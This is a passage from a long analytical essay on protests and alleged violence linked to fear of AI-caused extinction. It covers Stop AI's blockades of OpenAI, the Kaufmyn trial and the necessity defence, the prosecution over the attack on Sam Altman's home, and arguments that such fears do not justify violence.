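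One reply leaves majority rule intact. In *Democratic Disobedience* (2005), the legal scholar Daniel Markovits argues that lawbreaking can help a democracy when it forces neglected questions onto the agenda. Congress has not voted either to let companies build superintelligence or to stop them, so protesters who block a door can be demanding a debate rather than trying to overturn the result of one. This defence was stronger in February 2025 than it is now, because AI has since become an election issue and Congress has several bills before it.

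A short, open and harmless sit-in over AI risk is fairly easy to defend, because its participants are asking to be heard and bear most of the burden themselves. An indefinite blockade can be justified only if the protesters' forecast is right, which others dispute.

### From the first blockades to the courtroom

In a notice about an expected trial, Stop AI listed three blockades of OpenAI in 2024 involving its founders, Kirchner and Reichstadter. They blocked the road outside one OpenAI office on 12 September and the entrance to another on 24 September and 21 October. The group expected the case to reach court in January 2025 or soon after, and planned to argue that the blockades were necessary because OpenAI was "building something that could kill everyone".

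The protest that led to a conviction took place on Saturday 22 February 2025. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS AFTER CHAINING DOORS*, the protesters chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters that they were on private property but could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, and the police cited them and had the chain cut. Transformer reports three arrests, including that of Reichstadter, whose co-defendants were Kirchner and Kaufmyn.

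Seven months later Reichstadter tried a lawful protest, a hunger strike outside Anthropic. He demanded that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, meet him, acknowledge the existential risk from AI and call for an end to the technology's development. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days because, he said, his "body was beginning to shut down". Amodei had not responded, and the strike had failed to achieve its aims. Nearly all of the burden fell on Reichstadter, and Anthropic's employees could come and go freely, so Dworkin's worry about coercing the majority hardly applies. Anthropic was also free to refuse the demands, and did, even if the strike could be called emotional blackmail.

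The blockade case became famous in November 2025 because Altman received a subpoena on stage. The San Francisco Public Defender's Office said its investigators had already tried several times to serve it at OpenAI's headquarters and through the company's online portal, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event*. The defence wanted him to testify about the dangers of AI. Outside court, Kaufmyn cited Altman's well-known remark that the worst case is "lights out for all of us".

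Altman never had to testify. The court canceled his subpoena in December at his lawyers' request, although Kaufmyn hoped to have it reissued. That month the police arrested Reichstadter again outside OpenAI. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* reported that he had allegedly violated a judge's order to stay away from the premises. If he did, he is harder to describe as a protester who broke the law once and then submitted to it, though a defender could call the violation another act of civil disobedience.

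### What did the jury decide?

Kaufmyn, then 68, was the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in San Francisco. Her trial opened on 1 June 2026, and her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to ask the court to let the jury consider a necessity defence. On 9 June the District Attorney announced that the jury had convicted her on all four misdemeanour counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Mishaan later said that Judge Michael Begert had dismissed the count of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues".

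It is not entirely clear whether Begert allowed the jury to consider the necessity defence. He let the computer scientist Stuart Russell testify as an expert for the defence. IBTimes UK reported that the jury rejected the necessity defence, and Krueger said the same in a statement quoted in NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta*. If they are right, Begert must have put necessity to the jurors, and they found that Kaufmyn had not proved it. But the District Attorney's announcement does not mention necessity, and a judge can admit testimony about a defendant's motives without telling jurors that those motives could excuse her. The jury most likely considered necessity and rejected it, but only the judge's instructions could confirm this.

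On 22 June Kaufmyn announced that she had been sentenced to 14 days in jail and would serve seven. She could work off her fines and fees through 128 hours of community service, and the court ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan said they would challenge the stay-away order, but reports of the sentencing do not mention an appeal against the convictions. Kaufmyn said the verdict had made her "disappointed in humans". She had faced up to a year in jail, so the sentence was lenient, much as Rawls would have advised.

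She reported to jail on 14 August and is believed to be the first person to serve a sentence for a protest against AI. Her conviction did not deter all protesters, and four days before she reported, about 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours until they were removed (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

### California's necessity defence

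The necessity defence is the legal claim that a crime was excused because it prevented a greater and imminent harm. The standard example is a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. California's standard jury instruction requires defendants to show that each of six things is more likely true than not:

1. They acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to themselves or someone else.
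2. They had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Their act did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided.
4. They actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person in the same circumstances would have believed so too.
6. They did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

The judge first decides whether there is enough evidence on these points for a jury to consider the defence. In political cases, many defendants lose at this stage.

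Someone like Kaufmyn can easily meet some of the elements. She clearly believed what she said, and she did not create the danger from AI. The comparison of harms also favours her. If a blockade cut the chance of human extinction by one in a billion, it would save about eight lives on average, since there are about eight billion people, and eight lives outweigh the harm of a locked door. But the same reasoning would excuse nearly any minor crime that had the slightest chance of helping, so courts need the other elements to limit the defence.

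Imminence is a serious obstacle. Reichstadter has said that he and his colleagues had a right to stop "an imminent threat to our lives", according to Briefly's summary of the KQED report. But even superintelligence forecast within two years is a much less immediate threat than the blizzard outside the cabin. The best reply is an example from the legal scholar Paul Robinson. A ship springs a slow leak just after it leaves port, and the captain refuses to turn back. The ship will not sink for two days, but by then it will be too far out for the crew to reach land. Robinson argues that the law should let the crew act when they must act now to save themselves, even if the ship is not yet about to sink.

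People who fear superintelligence think they are on that ship, because they expect that nobody will be able to control such a system once it exists. This is a good argument against a rigid rule about timing. But it doesn't justify the February blockade, because the ship's crew can tell roughly when they will pass the point of no return, and Stop AI's members could not. Nothing made that Saturday the last chance to act, and legislators were still debating AI bills 21 months later.

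It may be even harder for protesters to show that they had no adequate legal alternative. They could write to legislators, sue the companies or go on hunger strike. They may object that none of this will work in time, and only an adequate alternative counts against them. American courts tend to answer that people can always try to persuade the legislature, even when it has ignored them so far. This can be unfair, since the legislature may never be persuaded. But the police had offered Kaufmyn the sidewalk a few feet away. To reject that alternative, she had to argue that sitting against the door would prevent extinction in a way that sitting on the sidewalk would not.

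The weakest part of the case is the causal link between the act and the harm avoided. California's list has no separate item for causation, but an act can hardly be necessary to prevent a harm if it doesn't prevent it. The blockade closed one entrance on a Saturday, and OpenAI's models ran on computers elsewhere. Even a complete shutdown of the office would have left the company's rivals at work. Reichstadter's own account of what the blockades achieved was that they had "gotten attention around the world". Kaufmyn said she was "just focused on getting the message out". Attention may be a perfectly good reason to protest, but it doesn't directly prevent the harm, whereas breaking into a cabin does protect a hiker from a blizzard.

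Russell's testimony could help with only part of this. As an eminent computer scientist, he could show that a reasonable person might fear extinction, and Altman's testimony might have shown the same, but neither could show that a padlock would prevent extinction.

Because of problems like these, a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Schoon* (1991) that the necessity defense is never available for *indirect* civil disobedience, in which protesters break a law other than the one they object to. The defendants had disrupted a tax office in Arizona to protest American policy in El Salvador. Stop AI's blockade was also indirect, because its members do not object to trespass law. The decision does not bind California's state courts, but much of its reasoning about alternatives and causation would apply there too.

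### How have other activists fared?

The California Court of Appeal for the district that includes San Francisco rejected a similar defence a month before Kaufmyn's trial. The defendant in *People v. Hsiung* was a cofounder of the animal rights group Direct Action Everywhere, whose members had entered a chicken farm in 2018 and a duck farm in 2019. Simpson explains in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* that the activists had consulted lawyers, hired a veterinarian and trained their volunteers in advance. The court thought this preparation undermined the claim of an emergency. It also noted that California law lets private citizens report animal cruelty and seek official action, and that there was no evidence the defendant had done so.

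This reasoning makes the necessity defence harder for conscientious protesters. Rawls and most trainers in nonviolence would recommend training volunteers to stay calm and warning the authorities, but under *Hsiung* the same care is evidence that there was no emergency. Stop AI announced that it would plead necessity before it carried out its October 2024 blockade, and defendants who had time to plan a legal defence will struggle to argue that they had no time to do anything else.

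The court did reverse the animal rights activist's convictions for conspiracy and for trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, because the trial judge had refused to let the jury consider a mistake of law. A law professor and a former prosecutor had wrongly told the activist that his plan was legal, and someone who sincerely believes such advice may lack the specific intent that those two crimes require. This comes a little closer to Brownlee's view that the law should make room for sincere conviction. The defense is narrow, however, and the court upheld his conviction for refusing to leave private property, which requires no such intent. Simpson, whose article advises agricultural landowners, warns that relying on a legal opinion written to reach a desired result will probably not count as good faith.

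Antinuclear activists have the longest record of using the necessity defense for actions against a predicted catastrophe. The Plowshares movement began in September 1980, when the priest Daniel Berrigan and seven others entered a General Electric plant in Pennsylvania and damaged nose cones made for nuclear warheads. The trial judge would not let the jury consider whether the threat of nuclear war justified their actions, and the jury convicted them. An appeals court ordered a new trial, but the state's supreme court reversed that decision in 1985. In a related case about protesters at a nuclear power station, the supreme court said the defense requires a harm that is clear and imminent, not "debatable or speculative".

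Most judges would probably see a forecast of extinction by AI as speculative. The nuclear danger was less so, because the warheads already existed and everyone agreed about what they could do, yet American courts still refused to excuse antinuclear protesters. The courts have not softened much since. When seven Plowshares activists went on trial in 2019 for entering a submarine base in Georgia, the judge ruled out a necessity defense in advance and the jury convicted all seven.

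British juries have sometimes been more sympathetic. In 1996 a jury in Liverpool acquitted four women over damage to a Hawk jet that Britain was about to deliver to Indonesia. The women argued that they were preventing attacks on civilians in East Timor, which Indonesia then occupied. Their causal claim was much stronger than Stop AI's, because the jet could not be used in attacks until it was repaired.

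A more recent acquittal is harder to interpret. In July 2022, during a severe heatwave, six doctors and nurses from a group that supports Extinction Rebellion cracked windows at the London headquarters of JP Morgan, a large funder of fossil fuels. Garden Court Chambers' *Extinction Rebellion medics unanimously acquitted despite defences being withdrawn* (2026) reports that a jury failed to reach a verdict in June 2024. At a retrial, a second jury unanimously acquitted the medics of criminal damage on 16 February 2026. The court had withdrawn every available legal defence, so jurors could not acquit on the ground that the climate emergency excused the damage.

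The second jury may have doubted part of the prosecution's case, or it may have thought that the six did not deserve a conviction. English jurors have been free to follow their consciences since 1670, when a court ruled that judges could not punish them for their verdicts. American jurors have the same power, although judges don't normally tell them about it. Kaufmyn went to jail for sitting in front of a door, even though the medics were acquitted after breaking windows. Protesters can't count on a sympathetic jury, and even the medics needed two trials to win.

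### Why does a jury's acquittal set no precedent?

In 2024, Stop AI's organisers suggested that if they won with the necessity defence, they might be able to keep blocking the entrances of AI companies. But a jury's acquittal does not set a precedent, which is a ruling on a point of law, usually made by an appeals court in a published opinion. Jurors find a defendant guilty or not guilty without giving reasons, so later courts have no reasoning to follow. If a jury had acquitted Kaufmyn, the next judge could still have refused to let jurors consider necessity, the police could have kept removing protesters, and OpenAI could have sued the protesters for its losses.

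American prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal, so the appellate courts that set precedent never review the cases protesters win at trial. Protesters who are convicted can appeal, and most published rulings on the necessity defense are ones that protesters lost. An acquittal might still have some practical influence, since prosecutors may drop similar cases when they expect to lose.

In Scotland, a higher court can review the law applied in an acquittal without overturning the verdict. In 1999 a trial judge in Greenock told a jury to acquit three women who had damaged equipment on a barge used for research connected with Britain's Trident nuclear submarines. The government's chief law officer then asked the High Court whether the judge had stated the law correctly. In 2001 the court ruled that she had not, and that necessity requires an immediate danger and an act with some reasonable prospect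 of preventing it. The three women remained free, but the ruling counted against later protesters who attacked Trident.

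## What threats and attacks have been linked to fear of extinction by AI?

A jury heard the evidence about Kaufmyn's blockade, but courts have established much less about the threats and attacks that journalists link to fear of AI. Two of these incidents have a documented connection to the belief that AI may kill everyone: the alarm over Sam Kirchner, a cofounder of Stop AI, in November 2025, and the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026. Neither had led to a reported conviction by late October 2026. Other incidents often appear in the same news stories, but they had different motives or no publicly known motive.

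| Date | Incident | Connection with fear of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Stop AI warns that Kirchner may be dangerous | He campaigned against superintelligence as an extinction threat |
| 6 April 2026 | Someone shoots at an Indianapolis councilman's home | None known; a note at the house opposed data centres |
| 10 April 2026 | Someone throws a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home | Prosecutors say the accused wrote about human extinction |
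| 12 April 2026 | Gunfire near Altman's home | None established |
| 15 April 2026 | A man at Anthropic's offices says an executive will be killed | None established |
| September 2026 | Vandals damage an AI laboratory | Unclear |

### The alarm over Sam Kirchner

In public, Kirchner called on the courts to punish AI developers. KALW's *Finding faith in the fight against artificial super intelligence* (2026) includes a recording of him at a protest outside OpenAI, saying that anyone found guilty of trying to build superintelligence should be tried for "the attempted murder of everybody on Earth". The demand is extreme, but he was asking for a lawful trial, not for anyone in the crowd to attack a developer.

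In November 2025, Stop AI said in a public statement that he had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's money. According to the statement, he had also renounced nonviolence, and the member feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. Stop AI kept him away from the funds, told the police about its concerns and expelled him.

The group said that Kirchner accepted responsibility later on the day of the alleged assault and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. This is the closest to an admission in the case, but it comes from the people who accused him. It also concerns only the alleged assault, and nobody has reported that he admitted planning an attack on a company.

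Members were still in contact with him on the evening of 20 November and did not think he posed an immediate threat. The next morning they found his Oakland home unlocked, with no sign of him. Stop AI then warned security staff at the major American AI companies. It said it knew of no specific threat, but that he might be a danger to himself or others.

OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices on 21 November. Wired reported that the police had received an emergency call about a man making threats near the offices, and that OpenAI had told its staff that someone from Stop AI had expressed interest in physically harming them. The police later warned that Kirchner could be armed and dangerous. These reports seem to contradict Stop AI's statement. The caller may have known something that the group's leaders did not, or a colleague's fear may have turned into a reported threat as people passed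 it on. No published evidence shows which happened.

No attack followed. Journalists still described Kirchner as missing in December, and later reports have added little about what he intended. Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that Stop AI said in April 2026 it had removed its cofounders after "provocative statements regarding violence", a much vaguer accusation than planning an attack. It is unclear whether there was any violence for the warning to prevent, but Stop AI had good reason to give it because it could not safely wait to find out.

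### What do prosecutors say happened on 10 April?

Early on 10 April 2026, a Molotov cocktail set fire to a gate outside Altman's home in San Francisco. Less than an hour later, prosecutors say, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from a suburb of Houston, struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn down the building and kill the people inside. Police arrested him there. Nobody was hurt at either place, according to the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

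Moreno-Gama faces state and federal prosecutions. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, has charged him with eight state offences, including attempted arson, attempted criminal threats and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at the house. Jenkins said the state charges carry penalties from 19 years to life in prison. Federal prosecutors have charged him with attempting to damage and destroy property with explosives, which carries up to 20 years, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. Federal law counts incendiary devices as firearms, so the firearm charge does not necessarily involve a gun.

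The federal prosecutor for the district, Craig Missakian, said he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism. Gold (2026) reported in *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home held without bail* that Missakian also said charges related to domestic terrorism were possible. Federal law defines domestic terrorism but does not make it a crime in itself, so prosecutors usually charge the underlying acts and may then ask for a longer sentence. The charges reported so far do not include a terrorism offence.

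The most serious state counts depend on whether Moreno-Gama meant to kill, which California law requires for attempted murder. Throwing a firebomb at a gate only to frighten the owner or damage the property would be other crimes. As evidence of intent to kill, prosecutors say he spent weeks planning and carried a document that advocated killing AI executives and listed some of their names and addresses. Heather Trevisan, the assistant district attorney, told the court it was "frankly luck" that no one died or was hurt.

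His public defender, Diamond Ward, calls the case "a property crime, at best" and argues that prosecutors have overcharged a young man who damaged a gate. Her colleague Nuha Abusamra asked whether they would have treated him the same way if the alleged victim were not a billionaire. Jenkins said her office would pursue any such case the same way, according to KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held*.

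Moreno-Gama has admitted none of the charges, and he pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His lawyer, Ward, told reporters that "Daniel's actions" appear to have been driven by a mental health crisis, which suggests that the defence may dispute his state of mind more than his presence at the scene.

### The account of a mental health crisis

Moreno-Gama's lawyers say the 20-year-old attended community college, worked at a pizzeria and had no criminal record before his mental health declined. Ward said at a bail hearing that Moreno-Gama began seeing a psychiatrist in February 2026 and has received more than one diagnosis, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. His parents said in April that his problems were recent and that he had never harmed anyone. Ward also said that Moreno-Gama had publicly advocated peaceful measures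 against the danger of AI, according to Newsday.

The public can't yet judge the medical evidence. Trevisan complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report, and Ward replied that she did not have to disclose more until 30 days before trial. In May, Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously ill but kept him in jail. The judge found clear and convincing evidence that Moreno-Gama was a danger to the public, and cited the "lengthy" time he had spent planning. The standard of proof for that bail decision is lower than for a conviction.

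A psychotic illness and a political motive can also coexist. A person's illness may make a fear unbearable even if he took the fear from a public debate. Careful planning doesn't rule out illness either. *A False Dichotomy?* (2015), by Emily Corner and Paul Gill, compared 119 terrorists who had acted alone with a matched sample who had belonged to groups. The odds of mental illness were about 13 times higher among the lone actors, and those who were ill were about as likely as the others to prepare methodically. The study can't establish what Moreno-Gama intended, but it suggests that planning and illness are not competing explanations.

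The illness could greatly affect how the state case ends. By July the court had heard that he had a diagnosis qualifying him for diversion, which allows a California judge to suspend a prosecution while the defendant receives treatment and later dismiss the charges. Ward told reporters that the defence was not seeking diversion for now. She said he had been suffering from acute psychosis in April and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The court scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which a judge would decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial.

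In late October, Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) reported that Moreno-Gama had pleaded not guilty in both the state and federal cases, and that neither had reached a verdict. The fire and the arrest are on record, but the courts have yet to decide whether he threw the device and whether he meant to kill anyone.

### What did the activist groups know about him?

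Moreno-Gama had been in contact with both of the best-known protest groups. PauseAI said he joined its forum on the chat platform Discord about two years before the attack and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but one was flagged as "ambiguous". The forum is open to anyone, and PauseAI said he had no role in the organisation. Maxime Fournes, by then its chief executive, called the attack "the opposite of everything we stand for".

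Stop AI had a clearer warning sign. Earlier in 2026, Moreno-Gama asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group says he stopped posting after someone told him it would. The question is alarming in hindsight, but people also ask it to find out how strictly a forum enforces its rules, and he made no threat that the moderators could have reported.

Stop AI's members knew where Kirchner lived and knew him well enough to notice that he had changed. The moderators of both forums knew Moreno-Gama only as one of many strangers who had typed a few messages. He had also discussed attacks on technology executives in an online exchange with the hosts of the podcast *The Last Invention*, so people at PauseAI and Stop AI may not have seen the most worrying things he wrote.

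### Which incidents had other or unknown motives?

Four days before the attack in San Francisco, someone fired 13 shots at the door of Ron Gibson, a city councilman in Indianapolis, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. Gibson had supported a $500 million data centre in his district, and a city commission had approved the rezoning for it five days earlier. Residents objected to its water and electricity use and to pollution. The motive looks fairly clear, because the note left at his home opposed data centres and nothing in the published accounts mentions extinction. The shooter is unknown, and Exame reported in October that the police had made no arrest.

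Almost nothing is clear about the gunfire near Altman's home two days after the first attack. Even given the timing, shots near his house are not evidence that the shooter was targeting him, let alone that the shooter feared superintelligence.

*The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal in July 2026, described further threats. It reported that a man entered Anthropic's lobby on 15 April and told a guard that one of its executives was "going to be killed". He said he needed to warn someone, and left without violence or an arrest. It isn't clear whether he was making a threat or reporting one. In the same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened its employees' children as punishment for something he claimed had been stolen, which sounds like a personal grievance.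 Police records seen by Ellis and colleagues show several threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, but such threats may have nothing to do with AI risk.

The vandalism of September 2026 is harder to classify. In *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, Wilkins (2026) reported that protesters had damaged a laboratory and left graffiti urging people to burn data centres. He described the incident in the context of growing anxiety about an AI doomsday. But someone who expects extinction, someone angry about electricity bills or someone who opposes all industrial technology could have written the same words. Some commentators also include attacks on driverless taxis and delivery robots, which have even less to do with fear of extinction.

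### What can researchers conclude from so few cases?

*Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is the most direct attempt to assess the violence so far. It compares that violence with how earlier terrorist causes emerged. According to Exame's summary, CSIS counts an attack as terrorism only if the attacker is not acting for a state, intends to kill, and is trying to advance a political goal by intimidating or coercing a wider audience.

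CSIS counts the attacks on Gibson's and Altman's homes as terrorism under this definition. It found no link between the attackers and no organisation behind them, and it describes opposition to AI as overwhelmingly peaceful. But it thinks opposition to AI could become a new motive for terrorism if some opponents come to see violence as legitimate and necessary.

Both classifications are provisional. Moreno-Gama's lawyers dispute the intent to kill. Police have not identified the Indianapolis shooter, so analysts can only infer intent from 13 bullets and a note. A think tank can reasonably use a lower standard of proof than a criminal court, but its classifications do not establish criminal guilt. Only one of the think tank's two cases involves fear of extinction.

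One case is far too few to show a trend. If such attacks occur independently and at a constant average rate, a single attack in a year is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from one every 40 years to five or six a year. The real uncertainty is larger, because an attack that makes headlines can inspire imitators. Counting the Indianapolis shooting as well would narrow the range a little, but it would mix two different causes.

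After the April attack, several users of the social network X called it "justified", and one called the attacker a hero. These posts show that the approval of violence McCabe worries about exists, but they are poor evidence of how common it is, because posting takes little effort and journalists tend to quote the most shocking posts.

Mauro Lubrano's *Stop the Machines* (2025) covers an older and much broader kind of extremism. It examines insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and ecofascists, who see technology itself as the enemy and have attacked targets such as laboratories and communications networks. Most people who fear superintelligence don't share this outlook and would keep nearly all existing technology. Lubrano's categories may fit the September vandals better than they fit Kirchner or Moreno-Gama, but nobody has reported the vandals' motive. Researchers who counted all these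 people together would get a larger number but learn little from it about what the fear of extinction leads people to do.

Researchers also disagree about what pushes people towards violence. Some blame the movement's warnings of extinction, while experts cited in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) blame the industry's talk of AI as inevitable, which they think can make people desperate.

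Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist who studies social movements, finds the violence less surprising. He told Duffy that people are "diffusely afraid" of AI and that it is "not unusual" for such a movement to produce a radical flank, a wing that uses or supports more extreme tactics than the rest. The term fits Stop AI's blockades well, since an organised group planned and publicly defended them, but it fits the attack on Altman's home less well. PauseAI and Stop AI both disowned that attack, and no group has claimed the man whom prosecutors accuse.

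## Does a belief in coming extinction justify violence?

PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack on Altman's home, but some critics replied that anyone who really expected extinction would have no reason to condemn it. Their moral premise is that human survival matters so much that people may do anything that lowers the risk of extinction. Their factual premise is that violence against AI developers would lower that risk. Anyone who accepts both premises has to accept that such violence is justified.

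The commentator Jordan Schachtel argues in Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* that most people in the AI safety movement embrace utilitarian ethics, which judges acts by how much good they do overall. For a utilitarian, he says, a larger harm justifies a more extreme response, and he concludes that the movement's ideology has "no logical ceiling on justified action". He thinks the movement's leaders seem sincere when they condemn violence, but complains that none of them has said what people should do if democracy proves too slow.

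Schachtel gets utilitarianism wrong in one important respect. Utilitarians compare the likely results of the available acts and choose the best, so a larger threat justifies a more harmful response only if the response reduces the threat. A burning house doesn't justify smashing the neighbours' windows unless that helps to put out the fire.

### Who believes this argument?

This argument comes mostly from opponents of the movement, who attribute it to believers who reject it. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Mowshowitz collects several of their posts. Some call the activists cowards for refusing to use force. One asks Holly Elmore why she doesn't attack a data centre if stopping AI is so important. Mowshowitz thinks the posts put activists in a trap, where they are a danger to be stopped if they endorse violence and can be ignored as insincere if they condemn it. Either way, nobody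 has to consider whether they are right about AI.

One possible exception is the man accused of attacking Altman's home, although his lawyer denies that he had any desire to harm, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). Even if the authorities are right that he feared extinction, that wouldn't show he had concluded that the size of the danger made killing permissible. Many who cheered the attack weren't reasoning that way either. The reaction Mowshowitz found scariest was in an Instagram comments section, where members of the general public approved of the attack for reasons he considers completely unrelated to existential risk.

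Some critics argue that because a belief in coming extinction could lead to violence, the belief must be false, or at least nobody should express it. Yudkowsky mocks this argument in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, saying it would be sound only if the laws of physics guaranteed that no truth could ever help someone argue for violence. Whether a superintelligence would kill everyone depends on how it would behave, not on how frightened people react.

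Yudkowsky also answers the charge of insincerity with a historical example. In 1945 many people believed that if every country got nuclear weapons, someone would eventually use them. They worked for agreements to limit the spread of the weapons. They did not attack the owners of uranium mines to prove they meant it, because other mines would have supplied the ore and every country would still have wanted the bomb. A few antinuclear activists later turned to sabotage, including the Plowshares members who damaged warhead parts in 1980, but hardly anyone thinks the rest of the movement was only pretending to fear nuclear war.

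### Would violence prevent extinction?

Yudkowsky's main reply is that the factual premise is false. He first argues that the people and companies building AI are replaceable. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, which he heads, Yudkowsky expects that Google would fire and replace him. If Google's founders closed all of its AI research, the researchers would move to other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, Nvidia would sell the same chips to the others, because they already want more than it can make. No single researcher is indispensable either, since someone else would make a different advance a few months later.

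OpenAI's history is a partial test of whether removing a company's leader would stop its work. In November 2023 the board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, lawfully and without warning. Within days Microsoft had offered to hire him and any colleagues who wanted to follow, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave. He was back in charge in less than a week. The employees clearly didn't think any other chief executive would do as well, so people are not perfectly replaceable. But if the board had held firm, most of the work would probably have continued at Microsoft.

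Many AI researchers defend keeping their very highly paid jobs by saying that others would take their places if they quit. Yudkowsky thinks they are right that they would be replaced, whether or not that excuses them.

He then argues that a ban on superintelligence has to hold everywhere. In his view, a product that endangers only its willing customers is a matter between them and the company. One that endangers bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, is a matter for local law, since people can choose where to live. But a superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet, so only an international agreement can deal with it. When some people asked him about a proposed national ban on new data centres, he told them that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a data centre abroad. They later added a restriction on exporting chips to countries without similar rules.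 Legislators can extend a rule this way, but someone who attacks one company in one city can't restrict its competitors elsewhere.

Yudkowsky then argues that stopping part of the research does not save part of humanity. Preventing one coal-fired power plant from opening makes the world slightly less warm, and preventing ten does roughly ten times as much good. Superintelligence is different, because a single one could kill everybody. If someone shut down 5% of AI research, Yudkowsky says, everyone would still die, only slightly later. The delay would be shorter than 5%, because research does not slow in proportion to the number of researchers who leave.

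This is the weakest step in his argument, because a delay can be useful even if it saves nobody by itself. A commenter on the essay noted that if a leading laboratory closed, the world might gain months in which to pass laws or learn how to control AI. Yudkowsky's claim that everyone would die anyway assumes that people would waste the extra time. Someone who puts the risk at 10% or 50% probably thinks that time helps, and may count even a short delay as progress. A better answer, from another commenter, is that some local efforts make it easier to build a coalition for a global agreement, but political violence makes it harder. The question is then whether the extra time would outweigh the loss of support for an agreement.

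### Does desperation change anything?

Finally, Yudkowsky argues that desperation does not make an act effective. He asks how certain parents would have to be that their child had terminal cancer before they started killing puppies, and answers that their certainty doesn't matter because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer.

The analogy makes the logical point well, but it has annoyed even people who agree with him, because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, while AI executives have something to do with AI. One commenter objected that whoever attacked Altman's home would not recognise his own thinking in the example, though people who think like him most need to hear the argument. The commenter suggested using a parent who attacks cigarette smokers instead, since people at least associate smoking with cancer.

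A closer comparison might be a drug that shrinks a child's tumour slightly but leaves the child too weak for the operation that could remove it. The parents would be wrong to give their child the drug, though the mistake would be understandable, because the drug does act on the tumour. A more advanced cancer would make the mistake worse, since the child would need the operation even more.

Even when extinction seems very likely, there is almost always something left to lose. Desperate people often overlook this and may feel that any gamble is worth taking. But if humanity has only a 2% chance of survival, a gamble that reduces it to 1% cuts that chance in half.

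### Why large stakes do not settle the matter

Suppose, for illustration, that an unlawful act slightly delays AI development and so raises humanity's chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points. Suppose it also makes an international agreement less likely, which lowers that chance by 0.5 points. Overall, the act lowers humanity's chance of survival by 0.4 points.

If survival is worth the lives of the eight billion people now alive, the delay saves eight million lives on average and the lost chance of agreement loses 40 million, so the act causes a net loss of 32 million. The loss grows with the value placed on survival. Some people also count future generations, and if that makes survival worth a trillion lives, the net loss is four billion.

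The general rule takes one line of algebra. Let V be the value of survival, g the gain in the chance of survival, c the loss, and h the harm that the act does to its victims directly. The expected change in value is

V × (g − c) − h

The critics are right that if V is large enough, the harm to the victims hardly affects the total, which is why such a simple calculation can look alarming. But V multiplies the gain and the loss alike, so it can't turn a net loss into a net gain. Whether the act raises or lowers the chance of survival depends on g and c, and nobody can infer either number from how terrible extinction would be.

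If the delay were worth 0.6 points and the damage to an agreement 0.5, the calculation would come out in favour of the act. So the argument from effectiveness needs evidence about violence itself, including research on whether violent campaigns succeed. But there are good reasons to expect the gain to be small and the loss large. The delay would be short because the target can be replaced. An agreement depends on persuading legislators and governments, who have strong reason to avoid a movement they associate with attacks. Companies could cite security to turn away outside inspectors, and employees who might have spoken up about a danger could stay silent out of loyalty to their colleagues.

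Such small effects are also very hard to estimate. Someone whose estimate could be off by a percentage point in either direction can't tell a gain of 0.1 points from a loss of 0.4. If survival is worth eight billion lives, an error of one percentage point in the chance of survival is equivalent to 80 million lives, so high stakes are a reason to be more careful about acting on a guess.

### Could fear or a coordinated campaign succeed?

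Replaceability is a good answer to the claim that removing someone would stop the work, but a weaker answer to the claim that violence might frighten others into stopping or draw attention to the danger. Readers of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* raised both possibilities. But frightened people have easier options than stopping. Companies can afford guards, and governments that regard AI as vital to national security have a strong reason to protect them. Executives who feel threatened might even speed up if they believed a technological lead would make them safer. Violence attracts attention, but much of it goes to the crime rather than the danger that supposedly justified it.

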